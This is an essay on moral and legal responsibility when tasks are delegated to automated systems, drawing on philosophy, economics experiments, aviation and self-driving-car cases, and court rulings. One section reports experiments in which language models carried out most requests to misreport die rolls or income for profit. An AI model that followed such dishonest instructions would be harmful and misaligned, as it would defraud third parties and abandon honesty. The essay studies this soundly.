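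Floridi's proposal would make the sensor supplier, the software engineers, the airline and the crew all responsible for the fully tested fault unless they could show otherwise. They would all have a reason to look for similar faults, and none of them could dismiss the passenger by pointing to someone else. But it would be strange to put the pilots who recovered the aircraft in three seconds in the same position as the company that wrote the software. So although the proposal is a good way to get people to prevent harm, it is a poor way to decide whom to blame. It may make a gap in blame matter less without closing it.

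### Whether calling it trust moves the blame

Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Calling an AI system trustworthy in the normative sense implies that it can be blamed in its makers' place.

Ryan also rejects Matthias's conclusion that it would be unfair to hold developers responsible. Any company that sells a product has a duty to make sure it doesn't harm people, and Ryan sees no reason to exempt AI because it acts more independently. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility when the decision system of a Level 4 or 5 car caused a crash. Some people object that holding companies responsible would make them too cautious and slow progress. Ryan replies that they should be cautious, and that carmakers already accept responsibility while continuing to develop self-driving cars.

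This shows that companies have duties before they release a product and may have to make amends afterwards, but not that they deserve blame for faults that no reasonable test would have found. Matthias could agree that society should make a company pay for such a fault and still think that blaming it would be unfair.

Ryan's claim about diversion depends on what people mean by "trust". Like Taddeo, an IT manager might call a supplier's updates trustworthy because she no longer needs to check them. She isn't making a claim about blame, and she will still phone the supplier if an update fails. Nguyen's account doesn't transfer blame to the machine either. People could still switch from one meaning to another, and a company might encourage them to, but that would be a fact about how they use the word.

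Calling delegation "trust" rather than "reliance" does not change what the people involved could do or know. Suppose the captain in the autopilot case tells investigators that she trusted the autopilot, then corrects herself and says she only relied on it. She had the same disconnect button, instruments and manual either way, so the investigators should reach the same conclusions about her, the airline and the manufacturer.

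What a pilot admits when she says "I trusted it" depends on the account of trust. If trust means leaving a task unsupervised, she is confessing that she neglected her duty to monitor. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold, she is saying what she expected, and she may have been watching closely the whole time. The passenger's complaint also depends on the account. For Baier, only people can have betrayed the passenger, while Nguyen could say that the aircraft came close to betraying her. Neither view determines who should have run the missing test.

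Taddeo accepts that people trust digital technologies, but observes that they reconsider this trust only when something goes seriously wrong, and rarely withdraw it even then. She therefore calls for rules on transparency, oversight and liability. The transparency rules would apply, for example, when systems make decisions about people, and the oversight rules when autonomous technologies are used in security and defence. On liability, she cites Floridi's proposal.

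Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", while Taddeo would keep the language of trust. But Ryan, like Taddeo, asks for ways to hold people accountable before and after an AI system goes into use. They can agree on this because the case for such rules rests on who can prevent harm and who knows enough to do so. A regulator could adopt most of Taddeo's rules without deciding whether people ever trust machines.

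Taddeo argues that a user gains from a system mainly because she doesn't have to supervise it. If so, it seems harsh to blame her for not supervising it. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether it was reasonable to leave the system alone.

### When reasonable reliance excuses

Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone who wants to adopt a dog but can't see the animal on offer. An AI system with a high reported success rate examines a photograph and estimates the probability that the animal is a dog. Every wolf in the system's training pictures stood in snow, so it detects snow rather than wolves. If the adopter relies on the system and brings home a wolf that bites her child, the question is whether her ignorance excuses her.

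Babushkina argues that anyone who uses an AI system's output as a reason for acting has a duty to consider whether it is a good one. She distinguishes responsibility *for* a decision, which concerns who should answer for the result, from responsibility *in* making it, which concerns how to avoid doing harm. A parent who is ready to take the blame if an animal near her child turns out to be a wolf, but doesn't try to find out, isn't being responsible in the way that matters to the child. Babushkina excuses people who were deceived or forced by others. Other users are free to look for more information, and those who plead ignorance must show that they had good grounds for trusting the people who supplied the system.

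This duty would be too demanding if everyone had to discover the problem with the snow, since few users could. But the adopter can instead leave the animal where it is. When a mistake could be very serious and refusing is easy, being unable to check is a reason to refuse. The woman who can get her state benefit only through a bad automated system can't refuse so easily, so she has a much better excuse if its errors affect someone else in her family.

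One of Matthias's cases shows how reliance can be reasonable even when errors are common. A program diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers and accepted more false alarms as a result. A nurse who sends a healthy patient to a distant hospital because of a false alarm has probably done nothing wrong, since the alternative was no diagnosis. She would bear some blame if she knew about the false alarms and told the patient that he certainly had cancer.

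Having good reasons to rely on a system doesn't excuse someone whose job is to check it. Even if the autothrottle had never failed him before, the captain flying Asiana Flight 214 had a duty to watch the speed, and he could have read it from his instruments. Those who gave him a poor understanding of the system can share the blame, but he is still partly to blame.

However, a duty to supervise can require more than people can do. Nyholm discusses an argument by the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that expecting drivers to pay enough attention to prevent them would be unfair. The two philosophers would hold all users of such cars responsible together, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Bainbridge's point about the limits of human attention supports their premise. If a company asks someone to watch an uneventful screen for eight hours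 and she misses the one warning, the person who designed her job may deserve more blame than she does. She would be more to blame if she missed it because she was playing games on her phone, since she could have avoided that.

Careless trust doesn't always make a person responsible for the harm that follows. Suppose Taddeo's two bank customers have each promised to pay an elderly mother's heating bill, and the bank fails to make either payment because of a fault nobody could have predicted. Only the careful customer can explain why she relied on the bank, because the gullible one picked it at random. If he had looked into it, he would have found the same excellent record and chosen the bank anyway. His mother may reasonably be annoyed that he was careless, but his carelessness didn't cause her house to go cold.

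Suppose the IT manager who stopped testing a supplier's updates after a year without faults works for a hospital, and the next update shuts down every computer in it. Her trust was well founded, but she deserves more blame than the gullible customer, because she could easily have tried the update on a few machines first, and the hospital employed her to do that. She would have a better excuse if the supplier had assured her that it had already tested the update on the hospital's own equipment. If that was a lie, the supplier would have to answer for it.

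## How delegation shifts conduct and blame

Whether the hospital's IT manager deserves blame depends on what she could have done and what she knew. Experiments can help to answer a separate question, whether her colleagues would actually blame her. They can also show whether people behave worse when they delegate a task to another person or a machine.

### Handing over an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people pay to punish other players. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One of them, the divider, could split 20 points equally, or take 9 for himself, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 each for the other two, the receivers. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. A computer picked one receiver, who could give up 1 point to take as many as 7 from the other players. Each point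 was worth 3 Swiss francs.

In another version, the divider could hand the choice to a computerised die instead of a person. Everyone knew the die would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows how many points the receivers took away on average. The version with a human delegate had 144 participants, and the one with the die had 132.

| What happened | Points taken from the divider | Points taken from the second player |
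|---|---|---|
| Divider chose the unfair split (human delegate available) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Divider delegated to the second player, who chose unfairly | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Divider delegated to the second player, who chose fairly | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Divider chose the unfair split (die available) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Divider delegated to the die, which came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Divider delegated to the die, which came up fair | 0.56 | 0.27 |

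Dividers who delegated to a person and got the unfair split lost less than a third of what they would have lost by choosing it themselves. Most of the punishment fell on the second player. Dividers seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% did when receivers could. The second player had no special knowledge or skill, so the usual reasons for delegating can't explain the increase. When 96 other students played ten rounds, receivers kept sparing dividers who delegated, and the share of dividers who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

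The receivers had a good reason to punish the second player, who could have chosen the equal split. But Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that blame shifts to the intermediary even when he can choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished him more when he made this choice than when the divider made it directly. He doesn't seem to deserve blame for the unfairness, since he couldn't have prevented it. The effect disappeared when all he could do was start a random draw.

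The die is more like a machine than the second player is, because nobody can punish a die. When the delegate was a person, receivers took about five points in total from the divider and the second player, whichever of them had made the unfair choice. When the delegate was a die, the total fell by about a quarter. A divider may have deserved less punishment for using the die, which only risked an unfair split, than for choosing that split himself. The drop therefore need not be a responsibility gap, though someone who believes in such gaps might see it as a small one.

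The difference between the last two rows is harder to defend. A divider who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points if it came up unfair and 0.56 if it came up fair, although he had made the same decision at the same odds in both cases. The receivers were partly punishing him for bad luck. Anyone who thinks responsibility depends on control and knowledge will doubt that the punishment measures what he deserved.

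Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility to predict whom people punish, based on how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. For example, if onlookers put the chance of an unfair split at 30% at the start and 40% once the divider has delegated, it rises to 100% when the second player chooses that split. The divider raised the chance by 10 points and the second player by 60, so their shares of responsibility are about 14% and 86%. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of unkind intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome. However, its success in predicting punishment does not show that the punishment was just.

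Involving another person doesn't always protect the one in charge from punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott let some decision makers use a spokesperson to announce an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced the split personally. A spokesperson only delivers a decision, so using one may be more like hiding behind someone than delegating.

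### When the driver and the car both fail

Unlike a die, an automated car can do its task well or badly. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (preprint 2018, journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. For the machine, the researchers combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

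In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who made the mistake, and it made no significant difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

In other stories both drivers failed, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver didn't step in. When a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in a study with 786 participants and about 13 in one with 382. The human's presence seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. A machine that was the main driver got an average blame rating of 57 when its back-up was a human and 68 when it was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In the second study, a fully automated car got 76, while a machine with a human supervisor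 got 60.

Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't explain why they blamed it less. Awad and colleagues compare their result with public reactions to the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. The public reaction closely resembles the result, but a single crash can't show how the public usually reacts.

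Both the supervisor and the people who built the car had failed, and the ratings for the machine included the builders. This weakens the defence that, if machines can't be morally responsible, as Trufanova holds, it made sense for participants to blame the supervisor as the nearest human who failed. These results suggest that a manufacturer could attract less blame for a faulty system by requiring someone to watch it, even if that person had little chance of catching the fault in time. This is how an operator becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and Awad and colleagues fear that juries would react in the same way.

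The difference between human and machine drivers disappeared in a third study, with 586 participants, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants also gave similar answers when the researchers asked who had caused the death and who was to blame for it. They may have thought that whoever caused the death in these stories was also to blame, or they may not have distinguished the two questions. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether a participant was judging causation or blame.

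### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can change how people act before any question of blame arises. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants in the United States saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

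One group reported their die rolls themselves, while three others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. People in the *rules* group told the program what to report for each possible roll. Those in the *examples* group chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: one honest, one that sometimes exaggerated, and one that always reported a six. Those in the *goals* group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

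| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, by rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, by examples | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method was available, and their honesty followed the same pattern as in the first study.

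Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every two as a six has spelled out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program and can tell herself that she never asked for a lie.

The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have landed on it about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle position because they didn't understand the dial or wanted to avoid extremes. Such choices can't explain the whole result, since the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or their programs reported. But the figure doesn't show that 85% of people set out to cheat when they can give a machine a goal.

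Like the manufacturer of Matthias's lifts, a participant who chose "maximize profit" could expect some misreports without knowing which ones. The researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common answers were right. So a person who chose the set in which every report was a six could hardly claim she had no idea what the program would do.

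In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. In the die task, they were not clearly more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. They were slightly more willing in a similar task about declaring income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. How people delegate therefore seems to matter much more than whether they delegate to a machine or a person.

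Humans and machines differed far more in how they responded to the instructions. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. People's refusals provide some protection against dishonest orders, which an employer loses by delegating to an obedient machine.

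The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop the three newer models from cheating. A direct ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but such a ban is useful only when someone has foreseen that kind of cheating.

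Delegating to machines doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick one who would give little away. Köbis and colleagues found a similar preference for dishonest agents, both human and machine. People may be using delegation to get what they already wanted, whether that is a larger share of the money or a group that cooperates.

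### How much the person still decides

The people who set the dial at least chose the goal. In many jobs the machine recommends an action and a person approves it, and it is unclear how much the person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. They call the result "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from a person's duties, her legal responsibility and her moral responsibility. Their general formula is:

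Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine carry out together. The Ys stand for what the machine measured, how it analysed the measurements and which action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. The numerator is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did, so the score is the share of the uncertainty that the machine's output does not remove.

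If the machine only gives one of two recommendations and the person makes the final choice, the formula becomes:

Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation.

Suppose a machine tells a factory inspector to reject half of the parts and accept the rest. If she always follows it, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows her choice, so no uncertainty remains and her score is 0. If she departs from it in 10% of cases, equally often for both recommendations, she still rejects half of the parts, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and her score is about 0.47.

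An inspector who overrules the machine one time in ten therefore gets credit for nearly half of the outcome. The score measures how hard her choices are to predict from the machine's output, not how many decisions she changed or whether her changes were any good. An inspector who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score 0, because its output would perfectly predict her choices.

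Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether a part was defective. The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the other half. Each student worked with two systems that showed a red or green light. One classified 69% of parts correctly and the other 87%.

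The theoretical score is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the system is. The measured score comes from the students' actual choices. Afterwards the students also rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Inspectors and system | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rectangles, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
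| Hard rectangles, better system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier rectangles, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier rectangles, better system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest difference between theory and behaviour is in the second row. The system was much better than these students' own eyes, but they overruled it far too often. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Their high score therefore reflects bad decisions, and a manager who gave them more responsibility in this sense would have ended up with more defective parts. In a second experiment with 30 students, the measured score for the same combination was 43%, again far above the theoretical 12%.

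The second experiment also included a system that caught almost every defective part but wrongly flagged 65% of the good ones. Its red light was weak evidence of a defect, so the model predicted that people would have to decide more for themselves. The theoretical score was 73% and the measured score was 85%. A person's causal share thus depends both on the system's accuracy and on how its designers weighed one kind of error against the other.

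Students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured scores. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately, but the researchers had to rescale the ratings to compare them with the scores. The comparison therefore shows that students knew in which situations they contributed more, but it can't show whether they knew how much. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

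The students were also asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with hard rectangles and the better system gave this an average of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and Douer and Meyer emphasise that the answers to both followed a similar pattern. Still, some students may have thought that a person can contribute little to a decision and remain responsible for it.

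Suppose two inspectors use a system that has been right for months. One examines every part and agrees with the system's light each time, while the other presses the matching button without looking. Both score 0 for their contribution. If the system then passes an obviously cracked part, the inspector who wasn't looking is to blame for missing it. Her low score doesn't excuse her, because she chose to contribute so little.

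A low score is a better excuse when the person had no way to contribute more. Douer and Meyer describe an operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. He has no other information about the target, so he can't tell a good shot from a bad one, even though a government could truthfully say that a human approves every shot. The designers could use the score to see, before anyone uses the weapon, that his approval adds almost nothing.

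These scores are averages over many decisions and assume that people's behaviour stays much the same. They fit poorly with someone who is learning or getting tired, as two of the pilots on Asiana Flight 214 might have been. They also can't measure what a person contributed to a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, have since developed measures for a single past event. An investigator could use these to estimate how much the weapon operator's choice contributed to one wrongful shot, but would still have to find out whether the operator could have refused to press the button and what he had been told about the light.

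## Who answers in law when a delegated task goes wrong

A court that has to award compensation or impose a fine must decide how much a supervisor contributed to an accident, though an investigator can leave that open. Legal rules often start with who was supposed to be watching. A pilot must supervise the autopilot throughout a flight and stays responsible while it steers. After a Tesla killed a woman in Florida, a jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver, who should have been watching the road. Britain has passed an Act that makes a company responsible for the driving once nobody in the car has to watch.

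### The pilot in command

Every flight has a pilot in command, who on an airliner is normally the captain. Under the FAA's general operating rules, that pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The corresponding international rule, in an annex to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, applies whether or not the pilot in command is handling the controls. A captain therefore remains fully responsible when she switches on the autopilot, just as she does when she lets the first officer fly. She also has authority to match that responsibility, and in an emergency that calls for immediate action she may break the FAA's flight rules as far as necessary.

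The rule determines who is in charge, and a regulator can suspend the licence of a captain who neglects her duties, but the rule doesn't settle who pays compensation. An injured passenger usually claims against the airline, and on most international flights the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires the airline to compensate her up to a set limit even if nobody was at fault. The airline can avoid paying more than that by proving that it wasn't negligent. So the passenger who broke her leg when a fully tested autopilot pushed the nose down could probably recover money from the airline, although nobody deserved blame.

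### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was flying through a storm over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. He was still in command of the flight, although he couldn't see any of the instruments.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next in its 2012 final report. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. When their readings no longer matched, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

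A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't identify the problem either. By then the warning had become misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data on the angle of the wings and the warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still up.

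According to the BEA, the co-pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft, and the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall. The BEA also looked at why three qualified pilots had failed in this way. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. No display clearly showed that the speeds disagreed, and the flight director at times showed cues that may have encouraged them to keep the nose up. The industry had not prepared crews for iced sensors, despite earlier incidents. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign blame or liability.

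French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both. It found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the deaths, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). The acquittal left the companies' civil liability in place, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

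The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but changed their minds on appeal. They argued that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor failures were and had told airlines' crews too little about them. They also said Air France had failed to train its pilots for iced sensors or tell them how to detect the problem. An AP investigation at the time of the crash had found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of pitot tube since at least 2002.

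On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The two courts therefore differed mainly about causation. The lower court could not be sure that better training or information would have saved the aircraft, but the appeal court treated the pilots' errors as a result of what the companies had failed to do.

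Taken literally, "solely and entirely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the crew's actions matter a great deal. The court may have meant only that those actions did not break the chain of causation that began with the companies. The ruling isn't final. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

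### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by shifting the blame to the person nearest to the accident. Air France 447 is one of her examples, because public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes even though the design of the automation had helped to produce them.

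The example fits only in part. The pilots had physical control of the aircraft, and lowering the nose early enough would probably have saved it. But they didn't understand the situation, and they lacked the practice that might have helped them understand it. Philosophers usually make responsibility depend on both control and knowledge, and the pilots met the first condition better than the second. Elish's phrase "limited control" covers both kinds of shortfall, but a lack of physical control calls for a different aircraft, whereas these pilots needed simulator training.

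Airbus and Air France tried to blame the crew. No court held anyone criminally responsible from 2023 until 2026, when the appeal court put all the blame on the companies. A French pilots' union welcomed the ruling and told AP that it would be "unacceptable" to hold the pilots alone responsible. If the conviction stands, the crew will have been a moral crumple zone in the companies' defence and in much of the press coverage, but not in the final judgment.

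The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a harder case. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car, to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements whenever the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to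 one.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, due to distraction by her mobile phone throughout the trip, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

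Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition allows. She could see the road and brake, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The limits of human attention excuse her only a little, because the system had been driving for just 19 minutes when the car hit Herzberg. But Uber had given one person a dull job in which distraction was predictable, and had removed both the colleague and the braking system that might have compensated. Vasquez deserved some blame, though she got more than her share because prosecutors charged nobody else.

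The clearest example of a moral crumple zone is still someone like Douer and Meyer's weapon operator, who cannot judge the shots he approves. Real supervisors usually have some power to prevent the harm, so it helps to ask separately whether they deserved blame and whether others who deserved it escaped. In the Tempe case, the supervisor seems to have deserved some blame, and others who deserved it seem to have escaped.

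### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla calls its driver-assistance package "Autopilot". In 2019 it steered and controlled speed at SAE Level 2, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his 2019 Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

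Most of these facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to a jury. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't warn McGee of any of them or apply its emergency brakes.

Tesla's case rested on McGee's duty to pay attention. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and told an emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He agreed that reacting to stop signs was his job, not the car's. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

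The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, replied that Tesla had made this kind of recklessness easy. Tesla wrote in the manual that the steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet its software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting their hands on the wheel. In three months McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", penalties for inattention that interrupted his use of Autopilot. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot engaged. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

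The plaintiffs could cite the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, which had concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to think the system more capable than it was and to trust it too much. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That hardly shows that most people misunderstood the name, but 7% of a large number of drivers could cause many crashes. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings admitted that she had no empirical study showing that the name confused users.

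McGee's evidence was more useful to them. He said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom wrote that jurors might conclude that McGee saw himself as a captain with overall responsibility, whose copilot could largely take over. This is close to step 6 of the argument, which treats a machine like a human delegate. But a human copilot who accepts the controls takes on a duty to fly the aircraft, and McGee had no human copilot to take on such a duty.

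Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because every driver knows it is dangerous not to look at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that the jury should decide whether that danger was obvious. She also held that the messages on the car's display were instructions rather than proper warnings, since they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. The manual did mention both. McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings in Florida, but the plaintiffs argued that drivers had trouble reaching the warnings through the touchscreen, and Bloom left that issue to the jury as well.

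In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). McGee bore the other 67%, according to Fintool, a financial information site. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages to punish Tesla and deter it from similar conduct. McGee was not part of that trial because he had already settled a separate claim, according to Fortune (2025).

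The percentages therefore understate how severely the jury judged the company, because more than four-fifths of what it has to pay is punitive damages. Like Awad and colleagues' participants, the jurors blamed the human more than the machine's side, but they still held the manufacturer liable. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In that case the driver had been drinking and his own side was suing, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo had only been standing beside a road, and a warning to McGee could have helped them only if he acted on it.

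Before the trial, Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Afterwards it asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or at least cut the damages. It argued, for example, that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a company owes, which would be about $127 million here. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has since asked a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs have answered that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. No ruling on the appeal has emerged.

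Much of the argument on appeal is about how such verdicts will affect future cars. Tesla says that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so companies that must pay for the crashes those few cause will stop offering such features. Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce have told the court much the same. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability encourages companies to build safer products.

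Either effect is possible, depending on what the company has to pay for. If juries punish a carmaker because its automatic emergency braking failed to prevent a crash that no other car's system would have prevented, it has a reason to leave the system out. But a carmaker can respond to a complaint about where drivers use Autopilot by limiting the feature to suitable roads, without withdrawing it. The jury gave one verdict on several alleged defects, so we can't tell from the award which of them the jury based it on.

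### When nobody in the car has to watch

Britain's Parliament has tried to settle such questions before most self-driving cars exist. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. McGee's Tesla would not meet that test, and a British driver who did what he did would be legally responsible like any other driver.

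Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives itself. The Act calls this company an "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driving seat is the "user in charge". While the self-driving feature is on, she commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light.

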